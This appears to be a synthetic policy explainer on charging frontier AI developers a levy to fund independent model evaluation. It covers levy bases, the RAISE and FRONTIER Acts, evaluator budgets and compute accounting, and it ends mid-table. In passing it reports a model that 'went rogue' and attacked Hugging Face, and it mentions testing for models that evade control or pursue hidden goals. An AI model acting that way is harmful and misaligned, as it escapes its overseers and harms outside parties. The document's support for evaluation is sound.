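# Setting levies on AI developers to pay for independent evaluation of frontier models

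## What is an evaluation levy, and what makes a good base for one?

An evaluation levy is a compulsory charge on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and it pays for independent testing of those models. No government appears to collect one yet. Other industries have long had similar charges, and regulators of medicines, banks and nuclear plants get much of their money from the firms they oversee. Like those charges, an AI levy would need a list of payers, a budget and a quantity to charge on. Choosing the quantity is the hard part, because the obvious candidates differ a good deal in how easy they are to measure and how easily a firm can reduce them.

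Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Several US laws and bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In an independent evaluation, a body that the developer does not control tests such a model or reviews the developer's safety practices. Testers might check whether a model gives real help toward a biological weapon, can carry out a cyberattack unsupervised, or evades its developer's control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, groups these dangers as "catastrophic risk". The work takes time and skilled staff, and it depends on access to data, logs and the model itself, most of which the developer holds.

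### Who pays now

Developers mostly decide whether independent evaluation happens. Usually, a developer either agrees to let an outside group in or commissions an evaluation and pays for it (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Either way, the developer controls the terms, including what the evaluators see and how long they get. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their labs with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic then brought in the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Tensions soon arose over what the evaluators may publish.

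The standard comparison is with credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities the banks were selling, and a bank that missed the top grade at one agency could go to another. Ratings stopped tracking risk. An AI evaluator who hopes for repeat business from a developer faces the same temptation to give favorable results.

With a pooled charge, developers pay into one fund and someone else picks the evaluator, so an evaluator does not lose future work by reporting a harsh finding. To explain why developers should pay rather than taxpayers, Kalkar and colleagues borrow an argument from the economics of safety regulation: firms engaged in a risky activity know the most about its risks, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Making those firms pay for verification addresses both problems.

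A pooled fund is weaker than it looks if contributions are voluntary. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against content decisions on Meta's platforms, gets its money through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million over six years. The trust is legally separate from Meta, but the Board still needs Meta to keep adding money to it. Developers could likewise let a voluntary evaluation fund run down when its findings were unwelcome.

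### Base, rate, threshold and proceeds

A levy, then, is a compulsory charge on a class of firms whose proceeds go to a stated purpose. Statutes also use "fee" and "assessment" for charges of this kind, and the name settles very little. The base is the quantity on which the charge falls, such as dollars of revenue. The rate is the amount due on each unit of the base. A threshold is a size below which a firm owes nothing. Proceeds are the money that comes in over a period, usually a year. One identity connects them:

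proceeds = rate × base

The base here is the total number of units across all firms above the threshold. At a rate of $2 per unit, a base of 30 million units raises $60 million.

A government can fix the rate and live with whatever proceeds result. It can also start from a budget and divide it up, in which case each firm owes

share = budget × (the firm's own base ÷ the sum of all payers' bases)

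and the rate falls out of the arithmetic. Lawyers call such shares pro rata. One consequence is that each firm's bill depends on the others: if a payer drops below the threshold, everyone else pays more.

The formula needs a base, and the choice of base can matter more to a firm than the size of the budget. In a hypothetical case, two developers share a budget of $10 million. The first has $8 billion of revenue and releases two models in the year; the second has $2 billion and releases six. If they split the bill by revenue, the first pays $8 million and the second $2 million. If they split it by releases, the first pays $2.5 million and the second $7.5 million.

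There are five main candidates:

- Training compute, the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train its models.
- Spending on compute, meaning what the developer pays for chips and cloud time, or in one proposed variant a share of its capital spending.
- Attributable revenue, the part of a firm's revenue that a stated rule assigns to its frontier models.
- Releases, with a set sum due each time a developer puts out a new or materially changed model, much as US drug companies pay for each application.
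- A flat charge, the same for every developer above a size threshold, so that the base is just the number of firms over the line.

### What the law already provides

New York has enacted a compulsory charge on AI developers, though not one for evaluation. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and file a disclosure statement with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley Rein, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

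Section 1428(4) of New York's General Business Law sets out the charge. Under the official text, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the department assesses large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the direct and indirect operating expenses of administering the Act. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share. If a developer pays late, the office can, after a hearing, impose a penalty equal to the assessment owed.

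The legislature set the budget in the formula above but did not specify the base. "Pro rata" could mean shares by revenue or by training compute, or arguably equal shares. The department does not appear to have chosen a base either, so developers registering with it could not work out what they would owe. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the department opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and that large developers must pay assessments for state oversight, but the article gives no method for calculating them.

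The New York State Department of Financial Services has written such formulas before. It has told state legislators that assessments on the firms it regulates cover its whole budget, and in April 2023 a separate assessment regulation took effect for companies with a state licence to deal in virtual currency. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* describes four quarterly bills based on estimates, followed by a final annual correction once the year's actual figures are in. The formula uses the value of the currency a licensee holds in custody and the number of its transactions, with bands for size. A similar structure is a reasonable guess for a future AI rule, but the formula doesn't help with choosing the base, because AI developers have no obvious counterpart to currency in custody.

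The sums will probably be small at first, since the oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written before the final amendments passed, describes the assessment as paying only for the disclosure filings, but the enacted wording covers the obligations of the whole Act. Even so, the cost of administering the Act does not include testing, because the Act requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their models but does not require them to have their models assessed. In November 2026, Governor Hochul announced a state center for "independent" testing of frontier systems (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Section 1428(4)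 does not clearly cover that center's costs.

The federal bill has a similar clause with an even narrower purpose. Section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act would have large developers register each year with an Under Secretary of Commerce, who would collect fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", which covers only the registration scheme. The clause again sets no base for the fees. The penalty for not paying would be $10,000 a day.

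Under the bill's other evaluation provisions, developers would hire their own evaluators. Every large frontier developer would hire a third party to audit each year whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The biggest developers would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator with a federal licence, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months.

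Neither provision finances a pool for evaluation. New York's pays for a regulator's paperwork and supervision, and the federal one would pay for a register.

The bill's sponsors address the credit-rating problem without a levy. A developer could not make an IVO's pay depend on the result, and neither could hold a financial interest in the other. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to act. These are real constraints, and a levy system should include most of them too. But developers could still choose among licensed IVOs and choose a different one next time. The rating agencies of 2008 also had government designation, and banks still shopped around. It is hard to know in advance how much the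 threat of losing a licence would offset that. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on how independent the IVOs are, which suggests that its drafters were not sure either.

### A fee set by expected workload

The most developed proposal for a compulsory pool comes from Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026). They want legislation that makes companies pay an "evaluation fee" into a fund, with the fee set by workload band. Before the period begins, someone would estimate how much evaluation each developer will need and place it in a band. The estimate would account for the developer's model families, the material changes it expects to make, the access evaluators need and the complexity of the assessment. Developers with larger workloads would pay more, on a sliding scale.

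Companies would pay in advance, because a developer that pays afterward can withhold money if it dislikes a finding. The law would also require a reserve and rules, written beforehand, for refilling it, handling unused balances and refunds, and dealing with a payer's insolvency. The reserve would pay for repeat tests and work after an incident, among other things, and neither the payers nor the original evaluators could veto that spending.

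A separately governed fund administrator would collect the levy, choose the evaluators and pay them. Candidates would bid by submitting evaluation plans. The administrator would screen the bids for technical adequacy, security, expertise and staffing, then compare prices only among those that passed. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but could not choose its own. The administrator would pay evaluators as they reached milestones, such as delivering an evidence package, and would offer no bonus for a favorable result or for finding more failures. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and the fees.

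Two precedents for this proposal show that a compulsory, rule-based charge on an industry can support a public body for decades, but neither funds a pool that buys the testing. Compulsory fees from US public companies and broker-dealers fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The US drug fee pays for the regulator's review of clinical trials, but drug companies still run and pay for the trials.

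Kalkar and colleagues also give no boundaries for the workload bands, no rates and no method for forecasting the work. The forecasting method may be the hardest of these to supply. They put the average interval between releases at the leading labs at about two months, so whoever sets an annual band would have to anticipate about six releases per developer, including some the developer has not yet planned. Basing the levy on workload is attractive because the levy is meant to pay for that work, but somebody has to estimate the workload. The developer knows the most about it, but has a reason to underestimate it because it pays the levy.

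### Tests for a base

The usual starting point is *Federal User Fees: A Design Guide* (2008), from the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Its four criteria for a fee are equity, efficiency, revenue adequacy and administrative burden. With some rearranging, these give six tests for an evaluation levy.

Adequacy means that the proceeds cover the cost they are meant to cover. Almost any base can meet this test in a single year, because the government can raise the rate. Over time, a base that grows roughly as fast as evaluation costs is better, because the government doesn't have to keep persuading payers to accept a higher rate. If costs rise by 50 percent and the base grows by 20 percent, for example, the rate must rise by a quarter to keep pace (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). A levy can also raise too much. The UK Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money* treats recovery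 of the full cost as the normal aim of a public charge, and a levy that raises far more than the cost of evaluation starts to look like a general tax.

The Accountability Office treats stability as part of adequacy, but it should be a separate test here because there are so few payers. Suppose four developers release ten models a year between them and pay the same fee for each one. If one firm postpones two releases, proceeds fall by a fifth, while the evaluators' salaries and leases stay the same. Such swings mostly cancel out in an industry with thousands of payers, but they would not here, so a levy on an unstable base would need enough savings to cover the evaluators' costs when proceeds are low.

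A good base also ties what a firm pays to the cost it causes. The Accountability Office's guide discusses two ideas of fairness, that those who benefit should pay and that those who can afford it should pay. Neither fits evaluation perfectly. The main beneficiary of a safety test is the public, and a rich developer with one unremarkable model may need less testing than a small one whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws. Charging for the cost a firm causes is closer to the reason for having the levy. A developer can also then expect a smaller bill if it makes its models cheaper to evaluate, say by keeping better records. The link probably can't be perfect, and a levy may also have to be based partly on ability to pay if the alternative is a charge that a small firm cannot meet.

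How easy a levy base is to measure depends on whether a trustworthy figure for it already exists. Revenue appears in audited accounts, at least for the company as a whole, but nobody outside the developer routinely records the operations used in a training run. A figure created only for the levy needs a definition, a reporting duty and some way of checking it, and the developer paying the levy will have helped to produce it.

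A good levy base should be hard to avoid. A firm avoids the levy if it cuts its bill without cutting the evaluation it makes necessary, for example by booking revenue in an affiliate or by calling a new model an update. A developer that pays less because it trains fewer dangerous models is not avoiding the levy. Charging developers when they report a change to a model can do more harm than lost revenue, because it gives them a reason not to report the change, and evaluators may then miss exactly what they were supposed to test.

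Administrative burden is what the collector spends on assessing, collecting and enforcing the levy, plus what the payers spend on complying. For most public charges, this is a strong reason to avoid an elaborate base. It should matter less here, because a collector with a handful of payers can examine each one more closely than a collector with ten thousand could. Disputes are the more likely expense. Frontier developers have large legal departments and could contest any term in the base that needs judgment, such as "material change" or "attributable", before an office that may have only a few staff.

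## How much does independent evaluation cost, and what moves the cost?

A levy that paid for thorough evaluation of the leading developers' models in one country would probably have to raise roughly $100 million a year. The evidence for that figure is thin. A few evaluators disclose their budgets and some legislators have named a sum, but no evaluator appears to publish a price for assessing a single model.

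### What evaluators spend now

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), appears to be the best-funded public evaluator. It reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, from October 2026.

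According to DSIT (2026), the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Dividing £66 million by 30 gives £2.2 million per model, but this is not a unit cost, because the tests took place over several years and the budget also pays for research on safeguards and on making models behave as intended. The budget may also leave out some computing, because the institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources.

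The institute's funding is growing. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* allocated it £240 million over the four years to 2029–30, or £60 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October, without giving a period. If the government spread the extra money over the same four years, the institute would have £90 million a year, or about $121 million.

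The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly" what the center needs (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). House Science Committee chairman Brian Babin thought the right figure might be higher still (*Opening statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). A separate House discussion draft would also authorize $100 million (Tech Jacks Solutions'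 *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*).

So the $100 million is a legislator's judgment, not a cost estimate. The $10 million is no better a guide to how much funding evaluation needs. By November 2026 the center had a new name, no permanent leader and a halt on publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

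Private evaluators are even smaller, but growing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, spent $8.2 million in 2025, according to the charity-data site Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but these may cover several years, so they can't be treated as an annual budget. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Its accounts therefore understate what the same work would cost an evaluator that paid for its computing.

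Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks. Its *Support us* page lists a $22.7 million general grant from October 2026 and a separate $600,000 for computing from July. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers or pursue hidden goals, became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, citing fast-growing demand for its evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). It does not appear to publish a current budget.

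### The cost of a single evaluation

The closest thing to a unit cost is an estimate based on staffing. In November 2026 Apollo Research described a pilot at OpenAI in which six evaluators worked for four months across training, testing and internal use of models, a total of two person-years. If each evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, the labor costs $1 million. At $1 million a year each, which could be realistic because frontier developers also want to hire these people, it costs $2 million. Computing would be an additional cost.

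Running existing tests can be far cheaper. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, ran AI agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each pairing of a model with a benchmark. Most of the gap between $500 and $2 million is the cost of skilled workers, who design new tests, read what the model did, question the developer's staff and decide whether a safeguard is good enough.

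### Staff and human comparison tests

Evaluators and officials mention pay more often than any other driver of cost. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, as FedScoop reported. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR must compete directly with the labs for researchers, while the labs' pay is "skyrocketing". Because the labs that pay the levy also bid up researchers' wages, an evaluator whose levy budget rose only with general inflation would probably lose staff.

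Some tests also need human comparisons. To learn whether an AI agent's performance on a task is impressive, an evaluator pays skilled people to do the same task and records how long they take and how often they succeed. The cost is simple arithmetic:

human comparison cost = tasks × people per task × hours per task × hourly cost

Paying three people $100 an hour to attempt each task in a hypothetical set of 50, for comparison with models, would cost $15,000 if the tasks last one hour, $300,000 if they last 20 hours, and $3 million if they last 200 hours. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) already lists work on simulating models that can carry out 200-hour tasks. Evaluators can reuse the human results on later models, so this is mostly a cost of building the test, but they have to pay it again once the tasks become too easy for newer models.

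Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formal account of why replacements get more expensive. They write the usefulness of a test question as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question or something like it has leaked to developers or their models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, because a question that every model answers correctly, or that every model fails, does not help distinguish the models. As models improve, c rises and the old questions stop being informative, so someone has to write new ones near the new c. If the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, the cost of keeping a test useful also rises ever more steeply with c.

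This argument depends on the cost of testing rising more and more steeply as models improve, which Esposito and Zhang assume. They support the assumption with data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from the hiring platform micro1, which show a premium for scarce expert judgment. That premium makes rising costs plausible, but it doesn't show how fast a test's cost climbs as models improve. Their argument about who pays is stronger. A private test-maker captures only part of the value of a good test, so it will spend less on one than society would want. It therefore makes sense to buy shared tests from a common fund.

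### Computing for long tasks

Computing costs follow a similar formula:

computing cost = tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt

Longer tasks raise the cost per attempt, because an agent that works for hours produces more text and calls more tools. If it also has to reread its earlier work repeatedly, the cost can grow faster than the length of the task.

The number of attempts an evaluator needs depends on what it is trying to show. A handful may be enough to show that a model can perform a dangerous task, but showing that a model rarely misbehaves takes many more. If bad behavior occurs with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent gives n ≈ 3/p. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 attempts with no bad behavior. Testing for one kind of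 behavior in one setting would then cost $3,000 at $1 an attempt, or $1.5 million at $500 an attempt, a conceivable price for a very long agent task.

An evaluator can save a great deal of money by testing short stretches of a long task, or by starting the agent at a decision point where it might misbehave. These methods may miss problems that build up only over a long run.

### Access, depth and repeat tests

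The amount of work needed to evaluate a model depends heavily on how sure the evaluator has to be. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly judges a particular system. The second requires more non-public information and a view of the whole company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out material deception by the developer. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues don't price the levels, but each step up adds staff interviews, governance records, model internals or training data to what the auditor has to examine.

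Deeper access also makes the evaluator a target for theft. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator holding unreleased models or their internals would need much better protection than a typical research nonprofit has, or would have to work on the developer's premises.

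Apollo Research goes further and argues that testing the finished model is too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the cause arose much earlier in development, where a test of the final version could not have caught it. It wants evaluators inside the developer with the same access as employees. Apollo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning seems right for failures that occur before release. Part of the cost therefore depends more on how many developers there are and how long evaluators stay than on how many models come out.

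Repeat testing also adds to the cost. Brundage and colleagues point out that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its software or its users change. They recommend occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Most of the cost of an update check should come from the extra reviews, done on a smaller scale than a first evaluation.

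### What automation could save

Much of the routine work could be automated. Software can rerun an old test on a new version of a model, compare the results and flag the differences for a person to read. AI agents can write test code, grade answers and search long transcripts for suspicious steps. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other evaluators don't have to build their own.

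The savings should be largest on update checks, where the tests already exist. They are less certain for hard new questions, because a model that can write a good question may also be able to answer it. They are also less certain for judgments about a developer's staff and procedures. Automated graders need checking too, particularly when they come from the developer under test or resemble the model they are grading. Cheaper testing may also lead to more testing rather than lower spending. If the cost of an attempt halves, an evaluator who was limited to 300 attempts will probably run 600.

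### How often models change

Three large developers released at least 21 general-purpose models in 2025. The count below excludes models with downloadable weights, versions made only for coding, and the last of Google's Gemini 2.0 series. A new whole number in a model's name counts as a new generation.

| Developer | Models released in 2025 | New generation | Point release or variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
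| OpenAI | o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3 Pro, 3 Flash | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A model's name is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, but the table counts it as a point release. Google revised Gemini 2.5 Pro more than once between its first preview in March and its general release in June, but the table counts all the versions as one release. A legal definition of a new release would have to be more reliable than the table's use of names.

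For 2026, the best figure is still Kalkar and colleagues' average of two months between releases, or about six releases a year per developer, which they do not break down by company. The 2025 table averages seven releases per developer, which is roughly consistent, although the two sources probably don't count the same things.

Public releases are only part of the evaluation workload. In a job advertisement with a January 2026 deadline, Apollo Research described evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks" on models from the major labs it works with, which would be about 25 a year for one evaluator with one specialty. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it has also run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on AI agents that companies use internally. A developer may use a model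 in its own research for months before selling it, or may never sell it, so counting public releases would miss the work of evaluating models used internally.

### How often the law calls for an assessment

Legislators have mostly chosen to schedule assessments at fixed intervals. Illinois's frontier AI legislation uses an annual audit, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require both annual audits and verification reports every six months. If five developers were subject to both requirements, the bill would produce at least 15 scheduled assessments a year, made up of five audits and ten reports.

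Other rules call for regular reports but let developers write them. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the state in writing. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign up generally update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

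Assessing developers on a fixed schedule makes the budget easier to plan, because the number of assessments depends only on the number of developers. The size of each assessment still depends on what the developer has done since the last one, so a six-monthly report covering three new models takes more work than one covering none.

### A cost model

These pieces fit into a short formula:

total = fixed cost + (full evaluations × unit cost) + (update checks × unit cost)

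The fixed cost covers what the evaluator must pay for even in a year with few evaluations, such as permanent staff, secure facilities and building shared tests. A full evaluation covers a new model or a major change to an existing one. An update check is a smaller test of whether earlier findings still hold.

Suppose the fixed cost is $60 million, and that in a year there are 12 full evaluations at $2 million each and 30 update checks at $0.3 million each. The total is $93 million. All figures in the following table are also illustrative.

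| Case | Fixed cost | Full evaluations | Update checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $60m | 12 × $2m = $24m | 30 × $0.3m = $9m | $93m |
| Twice as many releases | $60m | 24 × $2m = $48m | 60 × $0.3m = $18m | $126m |
| Full evaluations cost twice as much | $60m | 12 × $4m = $48m | 30 × $0.3m = $9m | $117m |
| Both of these changes | $60m | 24 × $4m = $96m | 60 × $0.3m = $18m | $174m |
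| Ten updates need full evaluations | $60m | 22 × $2m = $44m | 20 × $0.3m = $6m | $110m |
| Automation lowers both unit costs | $60m | 12 × $1.5m = $18m | 30 × $0.1m = $3m | $81m |

Doubling the release rate raises the total by only 35 percent, to $126 million, because almost two-thirds of the starting budget is fixed. The cost of each full evaluation affects the total nearly as much as the number of releases does, and longer tasks could easily double that cost. Reclassifying ten updates as major changes adds $17 million even if no extra models are released, so the definition of a major change affects how much payers owe. If a forecast is too low, a later correction to the levy can recover the shortfall, but the evaluator needs enough savings to keep working until then.

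Published figures support the $93 million total better than its parts. The total is close to the UK institute's $89 million and the $100 million that Obernolte wants for CAISI, but both sums would pay for research and standards as well as testing. No evaluator appears to publish a split between fixed and variable costs, so the $60 million is a guess.

The $2 million for a full evaluation matches the labor cost of Apollo's pilot only if pay is at the high end of the plausible range. It is generous by 2025 standards, since twelve such evaluations would cost almost three times METR's total spending that year. However, METR had free computing, and the access Apollo now wants would require more people. There is no public figure to compare with the $0.3 million for an update check. At $1 million per evaluator-year, it would pay for a little under four people for a month, which seems reasonable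 for a limited retest but far too little if the update changes how the model behaves. The volume of 42 assessments a year is easier to defend, since seven developers with six releases each would generate that many.

The formula's weakest assumption may be that costs rise with the number of models released. If Apollo's approach spreads, a resident team of six at each of five developers would cost $30 million a year at $1 million per evaluator, however many models those developers released. Some of that spending would replace full evaluations and some would be additional. The budget would then depend less on the release schedule and more on how many developers the law covers.

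## Can a levy be charged on training compute?

A government could charge a levy on training compute if the collector had access to developers' training records. It should set the total to be raised and charge each developer a share in proportion to its compute, because a fixed price per operation would soon raise far too much. Even then, compute would be a poor guide to how much evaluation each developer's models need.

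### The case for compute

The usual argument for regulating by compute comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). They wanted a quantity that regulators could use to pick out general-purpose models for closer scrutiny. A developer can calculate training compute easily, estimate it before training starts and know it before release. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design.

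Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. A developer that cuts compute to escape regulation therefore generally gets a weaker model. Developers that use more compute also tend to have more resources, so rules based on compute fall mostly on firms that can afford to comply.

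All of this would help a levy, but Heim and Koessler were proposing to use compute as a filter, flagging models for attention so that better measures, such as tests of capability, could then decide what a developer has to do. Rough measurement is good enough for a filter, since a 40 percent error in compute changes nothing for a model ten times over the threshold. Heim and Koessler could reasonably write that the exact details of measurement were not critical while compute was growing about fourfold a year. Under a levy, however, the same error would change the developer's bill by 40 percent.

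### What has changed since 2024

Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model afterward, usually took about 1 percent as much compute, but that can no longer be assumed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from 2025, reports that compute for training models to reason had been growing tenfold every three to five months. This training can also add much more capability per operation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

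Epoch AI wrote that piece with policy writers from Google DeepMind, whose parent company would probably pay any levy. They still saw advantages in compute, which developers allocate before training and auditors can check afterward. They also expected the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most.

More recent evidence is worse for a compute levy. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted a statement by Anthropic that most of its recent models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

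On those figures, xAI would pay at least five times as much for Grok 4 as Anthropic would for a typical Claude model. Some of those Claude models were among the most capable of 2026, and there is no obvious reason why Grok 4 would cost five times as much to evaluate. If the levy applied only to models above 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic would owe nothing for most Claude models.

### Counting from the model

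One way to count compute starts from the size of the model and the amount of training text. As a model processes a token, a word or a fragment of one, it performs about two operations for each parameter, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. For an ordinary "dense" model, which uses every parameter on every token, this gives

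training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The short formula for training compute, six times parameters times tokens, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared this with a detailed calculation that allows for long training texts and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 percent.

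Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. A developer would then owe the same levy on a model that activates 50 billion of its 1 trillion parameters as on a dense model with 50 billion, if both trained on the same amount of text.

Reinforcement learning causes a bigger problem, because the formula leaves out the compute a model uses to generate the attempts it learns from. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Its search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took about 10^11, so the formula would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute.

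### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips, and Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 percent.

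Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Suppose a run on that cluster lasted 68 days, or about 5.9 million seconds. At full speed, the chips would perform 9.5 × 10^25 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, they would perform 3.8 × 10^25, which matches the count from the model.

Now suppose the levy is $50,000 per 10^24 FLOP. This rate would raise $100 million from a base of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, equal to four runs the size of Grok 4. The bill for the 68-day run depends heavily on the utilisation rate:

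| Assumed utilisation | Training compute | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | $0.95m |
| 30% | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP | $1.43m |
| 40% | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | $1.90m |
| 50% | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | $2.38m |
| 60% | 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $2.86m |

The European Commission (2025) assumes a rate of 50 percent in the worked examples of its guidelines for general-purpose models. If a collector used that as the default, the developer in this example would pay a quarter too much and would presumably submit its own figure. A developer running at 60 percent would pay too little and keep quiet. Any default rate should therefore be high, so that a developer pays less only if it produces its logs.

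Across 23 models with both estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), although an annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean. The geometric mean reduces the effect of errors but doesn't remove it, so a developer that halved one of its two estimates would still cut its bill by 29 percent.

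Reporting both figures is also a weaker check than it looks. Developers commonly calculate utilisation from the speed at which the model gets through its training text:

utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak operations per second)

If the utilisation figure in the hardware formula was calculated from the parameter and token counts, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The hardware estimate then repeats the model estimate, so the two will agree even if the developer has understated the number of tokens. For an independent check, the collector needs utilisation figures from the chips' activity logs.

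### Which operations count

The amount a developer owes under a compute levy depends largely on how training compute is counted. The Commission's guidelines interpret the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose "systemic risk". The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* gives the view of an association whose members, large AI developers, would pay a levy. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, includes a one-sentence counting rule in its definition of a frontier model, covering the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

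| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
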